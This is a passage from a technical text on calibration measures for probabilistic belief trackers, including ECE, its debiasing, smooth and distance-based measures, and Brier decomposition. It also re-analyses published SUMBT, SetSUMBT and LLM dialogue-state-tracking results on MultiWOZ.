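Debiasing subtracts the gap that chance would be expected to produce. The simplest version uses squared gaps, and Kumar and colleagues took it from meteorology. For each bin with n predictions, stated probability c and observed frequency o, they compute

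(c − o)² − o(1 − o) / (n − 1)

and then average over the bins, weighted by size. In the bin of 25, chance alone produces an average squared gap of 0.01, and the subtracted term also averages 0.01, so the expected result for a perfect tracker is zero. Single results can be negative. If exactly half the outcomes were right, which is possible with 26 predictions, the estimate would be −0.01.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of predictions needed for a given relative accuracy grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than with the number itself. The correction assumes that the tracker states one probability per bin, and it doesn't recover errors that cancel inside a wide bin.

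The absolute gaps in ordinary ECE are harder to correct. Kumar and colleagues propose simulating new observed frequencies around the measured ones, recording how much the ECE rises on average, and subtracting that rise from the original value. They call this method a heuristic, and it removes only part of the bias. In the bin of 25, it would lower the average false gap from 0.08 to about 0.05. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the simulation with a faster integral.

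A bootstrap interval shows how much a result could vary with a different sample. The tester draws with replacement from the test cases to make a new set of the same size, recomputes the score, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 90% of the results form a 90% interval. For the 1,000 turns, the interval for the signed gap runs from about 0.17 to 0.22 if the turns are independent. Turns from one conversation usually aren't independent, so the tester should resample whole conversations.

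The bootstrap doesn't remove the bias in ordinary ECE, which is almost always above zero even for a perfectly calibrated tracker, so the bootstrap interval will usually exclude zero too. For squared gaps, *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an interval from a normal approximation instead of resampling, but its estimate is still biased for a miscalibrated model, by an amount that depends on the bins.

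Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, recommend a cumulative plot, which uses no bins and so requires no choice of bin width. The tester sorts the predictions by confidence and plots a running total of outcome minus confidence, divided by N. For the 1,000 turns, the line is flat over the first 100, falls with a slope of 0.15 over the next 300, and falls with a slope of 0.25 over the last 600, ending at −0.195. The slope shows the size of the error at each confidence level, and the end point is the signed gap with its sign reversed. However, most readers are less familiar with slopes than with distance from a diagonal.

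### Distance from calibration

ECE can also change sharply when a tracker's outputs barely change, even with unlimited data. Suppose the answer to a yes/no question is equally often yes and no, and a tracker always gives yes a probability of 0.5. Its ECE is zero. If it instead states 0.501 whenever the answer is yes and 0.499 whenever it is no, its ECE is 0.499, because each output is 0.499 away from the actual frequency of yes, which is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. With bins of equal width, the ECE is still 0.499 if the number of bins is even, because a boundary separates the two outputs, but zero if the number is odd, because both outputs fall in the same bin.

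This example comes from Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*. They propose to measure how far the outputs would have to move to become calibrated:

distance(f) = min E|f(x) − g(x)|, over all perfectly calibrated g

The tracker that states 0.499 or 0.501 is at most 0.001 from calibration, since moving every output to 0.5 would make it calibrated. For the double-counting Tiger tracker after one growl, the nearest calibrated belief is the exact posterior, which is 0.12 away. This distance equals the ECE.

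The two measures differ for the bin in which errors cancelled. The ECE of the predictions at 0.78 and 0.82 is 0.22, but changing both to 0.80 makes them calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.02. By that measure, the tracker has almost no calibration error. Its main fault is that it gives nearly the same confidence to cases with very different chances of being right. To detect this, a tester has to look for grouping loss.

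The distance can't be calculated exactly from predicted probabilities and outcomes alone, because the nearest calibrated belief may also depend on the inputs. Błasiok and colleagues prove that two trackers with identical records of predictions and outcomes can have distances as different as α and α², up to constant factors. For example, the same record might fit a distance near 0.1 or near 0.01. They call a measure consistent if it stays within polynomial bounds of the true distance.

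One consistent measure is the smooth calibration error. It multiplies each error (outcome minus stated probability) by a weight between −1 and 1 and takes the largest average that any allowed choice of weights can give. The weight depends only on the stated probability, and the weights at two probabilities can differ by no more than the probabilities do. Without this limit, the measure would equal ECE. In the example, the weights at 0.499 and 0.501 can differ by at most 0.002, so the smooth calibration error is about 0.0005.

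Błasiok and colleagues also advise testers who want to keep using bins to shift all the boundaries together by a random amount and add the average bin width to the measured ECE. The sum is an upper bound on the distance, but a loose one. With ten bins, a measured ECE of 0.02 shows only that the distance is at most about 0.12.

*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) offers a calibration measure with its own diagram. The measure replaces each bin with a weighted average of errors in which nearby predictions count most. The accompanying software chooses the amount of smoothing automatically and adds a bootstrap interval. In the paper's example, ECE is 0.161 with 15 bins, and Smooth ECE is 0.138 ± 0.016. If the Smooth ECE of the full population is ε, some randomised adjustment that moves the probabilities by at most ε on average would make them perfectly calibrated.

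Smoothing blurs errors confined to a narrow range of confidence, and more smoothing always lowers the measured error. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* draws its diagrams with the same software but fixes the smoothing width at 0.05, so results from different papers may not be comparable. *How Flawed Is ECE?* analyses exactly when ECE jumps and proposes another continuous alternative.

### Measures that reward honest probabilities

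On a finite test, a tracker can lower its ECE by discarding information. Suppose a tracker makes 100 predictions and correctly assigns 50 of them a 0.9 chance of being right and the other 50 a 0.7 chance. If it reports these values, chance alone produces an average ECE of about 0.043. If it reports 0.8 every time, all the predictions fall into one group and the average ECE drops to 0.031. A tester who selects trackers by ECE would tend to choose the less informative one.

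A measure is truthful if stating the true probabilities gives the best expected result. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) notes that some earlier measures, including the smooth calibration error, are approximately truthful, and constructs one that is exactly truthful for a fixed batch of predictions. Trackers work in a harder setting, where they predict in sequence and see observations between predictions. For this setting, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) subtracts an allowance for sampling error from an existing measure, and the result is approximately truthful.

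There are also theoretical limits on how well calibration distance can be estimated. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) describes a concurrent result by Gopalan, Stavropoulos, Talwar and Tankala about the largest distance that fits a given record of predictions and outcomes. Telling whether this distance is of order ε or only ε² requires a number of cases that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of distinct inputs. This could be a serious obstacle for dialogue trackers, because a conversation can take an enormous number of forms.

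### Top-answer, per-class and full-distribution calibration

The measures so far use only the tracker's confidence in its top answer. The earlier tracker, which always gives 0.6 to restaurant, 0.3 to hotel and 0.1 to taxi, would still have an ECE of zero if callers wanted a restaurant 60% of the time, a hotel 10% and a taxi 30%, because its confidence in "restaurant" would match its accuracy. But whenever "restaurant" was wrong, a system that relied on this belief would offer a hotel next, although the caller would be three times as likely to want a taxi.

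Per-class calibration would detect this error. It requires each answer, taken separately, to be correct in 30% of the cases where its stated probability is 0.3. Here, hotel has a stated probability of 0.3 but is correct in 10% of cases. The tester can compute an ECE for each answer and average the results.

Full-distribution calibration is stricter. Among all cases where the tracker gives the same complete list of probabilities, each answer must be correct as often as its listed probability. The following tracker, which gives four different lists equally often, passes the top-answer and per-class tests but fails the full-distribution test.

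| Stated: restaurant, hotel, taxi | Observed: restaurant, hotel, taxi |
|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.0, 0.3 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 |

When the tracker gives "hotel" a probability of 0.1, the observed frequency is 0.2 for one output and 0 for another, which averages to 0.1. The other hotel and taxi errors cancel in the same way, and the restaurant probabilities are exactly right.

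The full-distribution test needs a lot of data. If a tracker rounds its probabilities to multiples of 0.1, there are 66 possible outputs for three answers, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten. With five answers, 1,000 turns provide an average of less than one case per possible output. A tester with a moderate amount of data will usually have to test per-class calibration instead, or test calibration only on the distinctions that affect a decision.

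The choice of calibration measure can change how well a correction method appears to work. Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin, on ImageNet. ECE fell from 0.067 to 0.015, but when they computed calibration error separately for each class, it fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so small samples probably inflate both per-class figures, but sampling error alone seems unlikely to explain such a small improvement.

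### Proper scores and the parts of the Brier score

Log loss and the Brier score are proper scores, so they reflect information as well as calibration, and neither measures calibration alone.

The Brier score can be split into parts to separate these effects. Group the cases by stated probability. For group k, let wₖ be its share of the cases, cₖ the stated probability and oₖ the observed frequency, and let o be the frequency over all cases. For a yes/no claim,

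Brier = Σₖ wₖ(cₖ − oₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

The sum with cₖ is the squared calibration error. The next sum is the resolution, which is large when the tracker gives different probabilities to cases with very different outcomes. The remaining term, o(1 − o), is the uncertainty, which is the score for always predicting the overall frequency. Kumar and colleagues combine resolution and uncertainty into one term.

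Over the 1,000 dialogue turns, the probabilities given to the claim "the top answer is right" have a Brier score of 0.267, which is the calibration term (0.044) minus the resolution (0.003) plus the uncertainty (0.226). Stating a probability of 0.5 on every turn would have scored 0.250.

The split also shows how much a correction could improve the score. Replacing the confidences 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 with the observed accuracies 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55 would remove the calibration term and lower the score to 0.223. Always stating 0.655 would score nearly the same, 0.226. So even after a perfect correction, this tracker's confidence would barely distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, a weakness that ECE alone would not have revealed.

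The irreducible loss described earlier equals the uncertainty term minus the exact posterior's resolution. For Tiger after one growl, this is 0.25 − 0.1225 = 0.1275.

The split into three terms is exact only if all the cases in a group share one stated probability. If a group covers a range of stated probabilities, the terms don't add up exactly to the score. Chance variation in small groups also inflates the calibration and resolution terms, so the tester should correct for this bias or keep the groups large.

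### Two Brier conventions

The two versions of the Brier score mentioned earlier are easy to confuse. Kumar and colleagues use the yes/no version, in which an even belief over two answers scores 0.25 and the worst possible score is 1. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* uses the summed version, which doubles these values to 0.5 and 2. For two answers, a score of 0.30 is therefore worse than an even belief in the yes/no version but much better than one in the summed version. With more answers, the summed score for an even belief rises, reaching 0.80 for five.

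The portfolio study in that paper shows why a reference score matters. A language model gave probabilities for five market conditions. For "Crisis", its average probability was 0.550 and the observed frequency was 0.333, a signed gap of +0.216 when calculated from unrounded values. For "AI Boom", the gap was −0.204. The paper describes "Inflation Shock" as almost perfectly calibrated because the average probability was 0.165 and the frequency was 0.167.

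That comparison uses only averages, and a constant probability of 0.165 would have passed it. The Brier score for "Inflation Shock" was 0.142, slightly worse than the 0.139 from always predicting the observed frequency. Summed over all five conditions, the model's score was 0.957, worse than the 0.80 from spreading belief evenly across them. The sample was probably tiny, since all the frequencies are multiples of 1/18. The conditions treated as true were also only labels derived from later market returns. The figures are weak evidence about the model's beliefs, but they don't support the claim of good calibration.

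Log loss doesn't have two conventions like the Brier score, but it is much more sensitive to extreme errors. If a tracker gives the true answer of a yes/no question a probability of 0.01, the log loss is 4.6 and the Brier score is 0.980. At 0.001, the log loss rises to 6.9, while the Brier score rises only to 0.998. Log loss is therefore better for detecting a tracker that rules out true answers, although a few turns can dominate the average. Some testers replace very small probabilities with a minimum value to avoid infinite losses. This minimum affects the score, so it belongs in the published results.

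### Numbers to report together

Some studies already combine these measures. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) checks its conclusions from ECE against log loss and the Brier score, and includes reliability diagrams before and after temperature correction. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) argues that diagrams should also show sharpness, or how informative the predictions are. When it compared two correction methods, the trade-off between them was hard to see in a smoothed calibration plot without sharpness.

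For a tracker of one variable, a useful set of results contains the accuracy, the signed gap, a calibration error, both proper scores and the scores of a constant forecast. For the 1,000 turns, with "the top answer is right" as the claim, these are:

| Measure | Tracker | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.655 | |
| Average confidence | 0.850 | 0.655 if there were no signed gap |
| Signed gap | +0.195 | 90% interval of about 0.17 to 0.22 |
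| ECE | 0.195 | 0.014 on average for a calibrated tracker with the same confidences |
| Brier score (yes/no) | 0.267 | 0.226 for a constant 0.655 |
| Calibration part of the Brier score | 0.044 | 0 if calibrated |
| Resolution part of the Brier score | 0.003 | 0 for a constant forecast |
| Log loss | 0.848 | 0.644 for a constant 0.655 |

The tester should publish the table with a reliability diagram and histogram, and state the number and type of bins and any debiasing or smoothing. Every number in this table would stay the same if the tracker swapped the probabilities of its second and third answers. If another component uses the probabilities of the lower-ranked answers, the tester should therefore add per-class errors and compute both proper scores on the full distribution.

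## Scoring a belief over many variables at once: the case of dialogue

A dialogue system usually needs several facts before it can act. To book a table, it may need the area, price range, day, time and number of people, and one wrong value can spoil the booking. Its tracker therefore has to be right about all of these variables at once, but most neural trackers output a separate distribution for each one. Testing the tracker as a whole requires combining the separate confidences into one, and the usual method can make a well-calibrated tracker look badly overconfident.

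### Slots, values and MultiWOZ

Dialogue researchers call each variable a slot and each possible answer a value. MultiWOZ contains written conversations between people, labelled with the value of every slot after each user turn. Version 2.2 has 8,420 dialogues for training and 999 for testing, and the test dialogues average 7.4 turns. In one MultiWOZ dialogue, a user asks for an attraction in the centre of town, then for a restaurant in the same area that is neither cheap nor too expensive. The tracker has to infer that the restaurant's area is "centre" and its price range is "moderate".

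Slots differ greatly in how many candidate values they have. *Neural Belief Tracking* (van Niekerk, 2020), the published code for one such tracker, lists five for a price range: cheap, moderate, expensive, "do not care" and "none", which means the user hasn't mentioned it. A time slot has 290 values, one for every five minutes of the day plus "do not care" and "none".

The tracker in that code is SUMBT, short for slot-utterance matching belief tracker. A language model called BERT encodes the latest exchange, an attention mechanism picks out what is relevant to one slot, and a recurrent network carries this information from turn to turn. SUMBT compares the resulting vector with a vector for each candidate value and gives the closest value the highest probability. Many of the most accurate state trackers instead copy values from the conversation, so they produce no distribution over the alternatives.

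### Joint accuracy and joint confidence

The usual measure of accuracy is joint goal accuracy, the share of turns in which every slot has the right value. If a tracker gets each of 30 slots right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, all 30 are right in only 55% of turns (0.98³⁰).

To test joint calibration, the tester needs the probability that the tracker's whole top-ranked state is right. The separate slot distributions can't supply this number, because they contain no information about how often errors occur together. They only set limits on it. If cₛ is the confidence in slot s, and all the confidences are correct, then

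max(0, 1 − Σₛ (1 − cₛ)) ≤ P(all slots right) ≤ minₛ cₛ

The upper limit holds because the whole state can't be right more often than its least certain slot. The lower limit holds because the share of turns with at least one error can't exceed the sum of the slots' error rates. For 30 slots, each with a confidence of 0.98, the limits are far apart, at 0.40 and 0.98.

| How the errors fall | Turns with all 30 slots right |
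|---|---|
| Never two in the same turn | 40% |
| Independently | 55% |
| Always in the same turns | 98% |

In their 2020 study, van Niekerk and colleagues proposed the expected joint goal calibration error (EJCE), which uses the upper limit as the joint confidence. The tester finds the tracker's confidence in its least certain slot on each turn and uses it to compute an ECE, with joint goal accuracy (JGA) as the accuracy in each bin:

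EJCE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |JGA(k) − conf(k)|

conf(k) = average over the turns in bin k of minₛ maxᵥ p(v | s)

For the 30 slots with independent errors, the joint confidence is 0.98 and the joint accuracy is 0.55, so the EJCE is 0.43 even though every slot is perfectly calibrated. If the tracker lowered its confidence in each slot to 0.55 but still got each slot right 98% of the time, the EJCE would fall almost to zero, although each slot would be underconfident by 43 percentage points. A correction can therefore improve EJCE while making the individual slots less well calibrated.

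Multiplying the slot confidences gives the right joint confidence when errors are independent. In dialogue they often aren't, since a tracker that misreads one long sentence can get several slots wrong at once. The true joint probability is then higher than the product, and a calibrated tracker looks underconfident. A tester can at least show how much the result depends on the way confidences are combined by reporting joint goal accuracy beside the product and both limits on the joint probability.

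Joint goal accuracy below the lower limit also proves that a tracker is overconfident. If the confidence in each of 30 slots averages 0.99, the lower limit is 0.70. If joint goal accuracy is then 0.47, the signed gaps of the 30 slots must add up to at least 0.23 however the errors coincide, so at least one slot is overconfident.

With labels for each slot, the tester can measure these gaps directly. Van Niekerk's code computes an ECE for every slot and keeps the largest. Scoring the slots the user has mentioned separately also makes sense, because "none" is usually easy to predict for the others.

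### L2 error

The 2020 study also used the L2 error, which compares the full belief with the labels. The tester joins the distributions for all slots into one long vector, makes a matching vector of labels with 1 for each right value and 0 for every other value, and takes the distance between them:

L2 = √( Σₛ Σᵥ (p(v | s) − y(v | s))² )

The L2 error can reward overconfidence because it takes a square root. Without the root, it would be the Brier score summed over the values of every slot, which is a proper score. In the Tiger problem after one growl, the exact posterior of 0.85 has an expected L2 error of 0.36, compared with 0.24 for the double-counting tracker, which assigns 0.97, and 0.21 for a tracker that assigns 1.

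The distortion is strongest when a single slot accounts for nearly all the error in a turn. It weakens when other slots also contribute, because the square root is then nearly linear over the changes that one slot can make. Leaving out the square root avoids the problem.

### Five corrections for one tracker

van Niekerk and colleagues compared several ways of making SUMBT less overconfident on MultiWOZ 2.1. Their baseline was a version trained with ordinary cross-entropy, which they say tends to put most of the probability on the top value.

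**Label smoothing** lowers the labelled value's training target from 1 to 1 − (K − 1)α and raises the target for each of the slot's other K − 1 values from 0 to a small α. For a slot with two values and α = 0.05, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05. A network that fitted these targets perfectly would output 0.05 + 0.9p where the exact posterior is p, so 0.85 would become 0.815 and 1 would become 0.95. Smoothing therefore makes a perfectly trained tracker underconfident, and it helps only if something else in training has made the tracker overconfident.

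The study reports an α of 0.05 for all its experiments, but with this α the formula gives the labelled value a negative probability in any slot with more than 21 values. The software must therefore use a different version of the formula for the time slots, perhaps one that divides a fixed total probability among the wrong values.

**Bayesian matching** treats the network's output as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible lists of probabilities. The loss rewards the network for giving the labelled value a high probability and penalises it for moving away from a uniform Dirichlet, under which every list is equally likely.

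**Temperature scaling** applies a single temperature, which the researchers fitted on separate development data. The fitted temperature was 1.73 for the cross-entropy tracker and 1.00, meaning no change, for the label-smoothed one.

**Dropout ensembles** run one network 35 times with different units switched off at random and average the probabilities.

**The model ensemble** averages ten separately trained networks, each with label smoothing and its own random sample of 7,500 dialogues. Averaging lowers confidence wherever the networks disagree. Suppose seven trackers give 0.9 to "cheap" and 0.1 to "moderate", and the other three do the reverse. The average for "cheap" is then 0.66. In any one slot, the ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members, so averaging reduces overconfidence as long as accuracy doesn't fall. If the members were already calibrated but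 disagreed, the ensemble would be underconfident.

For top-3 accuracy, a slot counts as right if its true value is among the tracker's first three choices, as long as the slot has at least five possible values.

| Version of SUMBT | Joint goal accuracy | Top-3 joint accuracy | EJCE as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 46.78% | 69.97% | 1.996 |
| Cross-entropy, temperature 1.73 | 46.78% | 69.97% | 4.758 |
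| Cross-entropy, dropout ensemble | 47.18% | 71.14% | 2.909 |
| Label smoothing | 46.32% | 74.57% | 1.292 |
| Label smoothing, dropout ensemble | 46.36% | 76.12% | 2.217 |
| Label smoothing, ten-model ensemble | 48.41% | 84.08% | 0.841 |
| Bayesian matching | 31.03% | 45.16% | 4.922 |

Label smoothing reduced EJCE by about a third, and the ten-model ensemble reduced it by another third. The differences in joint goal accuracy are mostly too small to interpret, since the test set has only about a thousand dialogues.

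The improvement in top-3 accuracy is much larger. Every slot's true value was among the first two choices in 77% of turns with the ensemble, compared with 65% with the cross-entropy tracker. This helps a system that has to decide what to ask next, but top-3 accuracy measures the order of the values. Temperature scaling does not change that order, so the first two rows have the same top-3 accuracy.

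Dropout made calibration worse by van Niekerk and colleagues' own measure, although they write that both kinds of ensemble improve calibration and avoid the baseline's overconfidence. With dropout, EJCE rose from 1.996 to 2.909 for cross-entropy and from 1.292 to 2.217 for label smoothing. Dropout could have removed the overconfidence by making the tracker strongly underconfident, but that would not improve calibration.

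The study attributes the failure of Bayesian matching to the difficulty of choosing a prior, but a mismatch between the printed loss and the code may also explain it. The printed loss compares the whole predicted Dirichlet distribution with the uniform one, so it penalises a network for being too certain about the probabilities themselves. Van Niekerk's code compares only the averages of the two distributions, which leaves out that penalty. If the experiments used this code, they did not test the printed method.

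### Calibration errors above 1

The published values of EJCE can't come from the published formula. The bin weights add up to 1 and no gap can exceed 1, so EJCE can't exceed 1, but most of the values do. They aren't percentages either, because an error of 1.996% would mean the baseline was almost perfectly calibrated, whereas the study presents the baseline as the overconfident case.

The likely cause is the divisor in van Niekerk's code for EJCE. The function counts the turns in each bin, then divides by the first dimension of a table arranged by dialogue, turn and value. It therefore appears to divide by the number of dialogues instead of the number of turns, which would inflate the result by roughly the average number of turns in a dialogue.

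*Uncertainty Measures in Neural Belief Tracking* (van Niekerk, Malinin and colleagues, 2021) supports this reading. It reports calibration errors of 25.46% for SUMBT and 10.73% for the ten-model ensemble. Both 2020 figures are 7.84 times as large, and the average test dialogue has about 7.4 turns. On the corrected scale, label smoothing alone gives an error of about 16%.

The match also suggests that the 2021 figures still use the least certain slot's confidence as the joint confidence. If so, even a calibration error of 25.46% doesn't prove that any slot was overconfident. A tracker with one slot at 0.72 and 29 at 0.985, all independent and perfectly calibrated, would have a joint confidence of 0.72 but a joint goal accuracy of 0.46. SUMBT's accuracy was 0.47, and its average joint confidence was also 0.72 if all of its calibration error came from joint confidence being too high.

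The drop from 25.46% to 10.73% is equally ambiguous. It means the ensemble's lowest slot confidence was closer to its joint accuracy, which could happen because overconfident slots became calibrated or because calibrated slots became underconfident. Measuring ECE for each slot would distinguish these cases.

### Why temperature scaling appeared to fail

Temperature scaling raised the published EJCE from 1.996 to 4.758. Van Niekerk and colleagues explain that it applies the same correction to every observation. This could explain why scaling failed to help, but not why it raised the error. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, so a search for the lowest EJCE on the development data would have returned 1 if every other temperature made the EJCE worse. Either the search minimised a different quantity, or scaling affected the test data very differently from the development data.

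Slot size is a more specific explanation. If a slot has two values and the tracker gives one of them a probability of 0.99, a temperature of 1.73 lowers that probability to 0.93. If the slot has 290 values and the remaining 0.01 is spread evenly over the others, the same temperature lowers it to 0.57, because every unlikely value gains some probability. EJCE depends only on the least certain slot, so it measures the slot that the temperature has flattened most. A separate temperature for each slot, or for each group of similarly sized slots, would reduce this problem.

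Even severe flattening can't account for all of the increase. Dividing the published value of 4.758 by 7.84 gives 0.61. If the tracker had a joint confidence of zero on every turn, its error would equal its accuracy, 0.47. If it were certain on every turn, its error would be 0.53. The error could reach 0.61 only if the tracker were more confident on turns it got wrong than on turns it got right, and nothing else in the results suggests that it was.

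The excess may come from the code, which pads every dialogue to 12 turns with empty turns. It excludes these when it computes accuracy but includes them when it counts the size of each bin. If temperature scaling moved the real turns into the same low-confidence bins as the empty ones, those bins would have received too much weight, and a value of 4.758 would be possible. This is a conjecture, because it depends on the probabilities SUMBT assigns to empty turns. Still, the published figure is poor evidence against temperature scaling for dialogue trackers.

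### The L2 bound for state trackers

van Niekerk and colleagues argue that belief trackers make up for their lower accuracy with better estimates of uncertainty. Their evidence is the L2 error, which was 1.1075 for SUMBT and 1.1041 for the ensemble. For the best state trackers, which had joint goal accuracies just below 56%, they calculated the lowest possible L2 error by assuming that the tracker never gets more than one slot wrong. They give this lower bound as 1.2445, worse than the error of either belief tracker.

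The bound should be exactly half the printed value under the study's own definition. A state tracker gives probability 1 to one value. If that value is wrong, belief and label differ by 1 at both the chosen value and the true value, so the L2 error is √2, or 1.41. With one such error in 44% of turns, the average is 0.44 × √2 = 0.62. The L2 function in van Niekerk's code also gives √2 for one wrong slot.

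The corrected bound of 0.62 is well below the belief trackers' 1.10, so the comparison no longer shows that belief trackers do better. The state trackers' actual errors are probably above the bound, since a wrong turn often contains several wrong slots. SUMBT's L2 error averages at most 2.08 per wrong turn. A state tracker with 56% accuracy and errors of that size would have an L2 error of about 0.92, still lower than SUMBT's. The belief trackers may well be more useful to the rest of a dialogue system, but this measure doesn't show that they are.

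### Ensembles and distillation in 2021

In 2021, van Niekerk and colleagues introduced SetSUMBT, a version of SUMBT that represents each slot and value by a sequence of vectors instead of a single vector, and encodes text with a newer language model. They trained it with label smoothing, then built a ten-model ensemble and two compressed versions of that ensemble.

They compressed the ensemble because it was slow. One SetSUMBT network took 78 milliseconds to process a turn on their hardware, and ten took 768. Distillation avoids this by training a single network to imitate the ensemble. In ordinary distillation, the new network learns to reproduce the ensemble's average distribution, which preserves the ensemble's confidence but not how much its members disagreed.

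The average doesn't show how much the trackers disagree. Suppose one tracker gives a hotel's price range 0.9 for "cheap" and 0.1 for "moderate", and another gives the reverse. Their average is an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each tracker's own distribution has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. In the study's terms, the entropy of the average is the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the trackers is the data uncertainty, and the difference, here 0.53 bits, is the knowledge uncertainty. If both trackers had given an even split, the average would have been the same but the knowledge uncertainty would have been zero. Distribution distillation keeps the information about disagreement by training the single network to output a Dirichlet distribution that reproduces the spread of the trackers' answers.

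| Tracker | Joint goal accuracy | L2 error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUMBT | 46.78% | 1.1075 | 25.46% |
| SUMBT, ten-model ensemble | 48.71% | 1.1042 | 10.73% |
| SetSUMBT | 51.11% | 1.2386 | 15.13% |
| SetSUMBT, ten-model ensemble | 52.04% | 1.1936 | 6.84% |
| SetSUMBT, distillation | 52.26% | 1.1782 | 7.54% |
| SetSUMBT, distribution distillation | 51.22% | 1.1948 | 7.09% |

Label smoothing could explain most of the difference between SUMBT's 25.46% and SetSUMBT's 15.13%. The SUMBT in the first row was trained with cross-entropy, and the label-smoothed SUMBT from 2020 would have scored about 16% on the same scale. SetSUMBT's design seems to have improved accuracy much more than calibration.

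Ensembling SetSUMBT roughly halved the error again, and both distilled networks kept nearly all of the gain with a tenth of the computation. With some 7,400 test turns, chance alone would produce an error of around 1%, so the remaining 7% probably reflects real miscalibration, but the differences among the last three rows are too small to rank the methods. The reliability diagram gives a slightly different order from the table. The researchers judged the old SUMBT ensemble to be closest to the diagonal, although its ECE is higher than those of the SetSUMBT ensemble and both distilled networks. This may be because the diagram doesn't show how many turns each bin contains.

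SetSUMBT has a worse L2 error than SUMBT, although it is more accurate and has a lower ECE. Part of the difference may come from label smoothing, which leaves a little probability on wrong values even when the top value is right. If a tracker with 30 slots gives each right value 0.95 and puts the remaining 0.05 on one other value, its L2 error is 0.39 on a turn with no mistakes. But the ensemble of label-smoothed SUMBT trackers doesn't show the same increase, so smoothing can't be the whole explanation. SetSUMBT might also make more mistakes in the turns it gets wrong, which joint goal accuracy would not show.

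### Wrong labels that look like overconfidence

All of these scores are calculated as if the labels in MultiWOZ were correct, but many are wrong. In *A Confidence-based Acquisition Model for Self-supervised Active Learning and Label Correction*, van Niekerk, Geishauser and colleagues (2023) say that crowd workers produced inconsistent annotations in every version of the dataset. They believe that inconsistent data, rather than weak models, had stopped trackers from improving.

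A wrong label makes a correct answer look like an error. Suppose a tracker states a probability of 0.95 and is right about what the user wants 95% of the time. If 5% of the labels are wrong, independently of the tracker's errors, its answers match the labels only about 90% of the time, so it appears overconfident by about 5 percentage points.

The effect is much larger for joint measures. If each of 30 slots has the wrong label in 1% of turns, independently of the others, only 74% of turns have no labelling mistake. A tracker that always assigned probability 1 to what the user actually wanted would then have a joint goal accuracy of 74% and a joint calibration error of 26%, about the same as SUMBT's 25.46%. Real labelling mistakes tend to cluster, which leaves more turns without any, but a value that an annotator overlooks early in a dialogue can stay missing for the rest of it.

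Systematic mistakes have a different effect. If annotators regularly ignore a certain kind of request, a tracker trained on their labels can learn to ignore it too. Its confidence may then agree with the test labels but still be far too high as an estimate of whether it has understood the user. A tester can estimate both effects by having experts relabel a random sample of test turns and computing the scores with the old and new labels. The sample has to be random because experts who checked only turns where the tracker confidently disagreed with the label would find the labelling mistakes that count against the tracker and miss those that count in its favour.

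Van Niekerk and colleagues (2023) automate part of this work. They train one tracker on ordinary data and another on data with deliberately wrong labels. They then feed the probabilities and uncertainties of both into a further network, which estimates whether a given label is right. This network also uses information from the other slots, and did worse without that information. They report that different kinds of tracker performed better with the corrected labels.

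Such corrections are risky for a calibration test. The researchers warn that earlier methods of this kind often relied on overconfident predictions, which can introduce more bias. In the extreme case, a program would replace every label that a tracker confidently rejected with the tracker's own answer. Every confident answer would then count as correct, and the test could no longer detect overconfidence.

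### Language models as dialogue trackers

A language model can track a dialogue by writing slots and values as text, without a fixed list of candidates. *Confidence Estimation for LLM-Based Dialogue State Tracking* (2024) tested this approach on MultiWOZ 2.2 with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. On each turn, Sun, Dey and colleagues asked the model first for the domain and then for any new values, and a simple rule carried the old values forward. Both models are old by 2026 standards, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but the methods for obtaining confidence scores still apply.

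Sun and colleagues compared four confidences for each slot-value pair:

- The token confidence multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the slot name and the value.
- The surface score averages the logarithms of the token probabilities. As printed, it is a negative number, so it needs some conversion before it can serve as a probability.
- The stated confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that the model writes beside its answer.
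- The combined confidence is a weighted sum of the other three, with weights fitted by linear regression on the validation data.

They describe the area under the ROC curve (AUC) as a measure of calibration. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for confidences unrelated to correctness and 1 for a perfect ranking. Changing the confidences without changing their order leaves AUC the same, so AUC can't detect overconfidence.

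In the Tiger problem, for example, the exact posterior after two growls has a confidence of 0.97 if they agree and 0.5 if they conflict, and its AUC is 0.85. A tracker with a confidence of 0.99 when the growls agreed and 0.98 when they conflicted would have the same AUC, although it would be overconfident by 48 percentage points in the second case.

The study also reports ECE, and the two measures give very different pictures. These results are for prompts without worked examples.

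| Model and type of confidence | Joint goal accuracy | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, stated | 36.1% | 0.529 | 0.345 |
| Llama 3, stated | 14.7% | 0.561 | 0.364 |
| Llama 3, token | 14.7% | 0.624 | 0.164 |
| Llama 3, combined | 14.7% | 0.655 | 0.032 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3, stated | 44.6% | 0.506 | 0.310 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3, token | 44.6% | 0.722 | 0.164 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3, combined | 44.6% | 0.725 | 0.018 |

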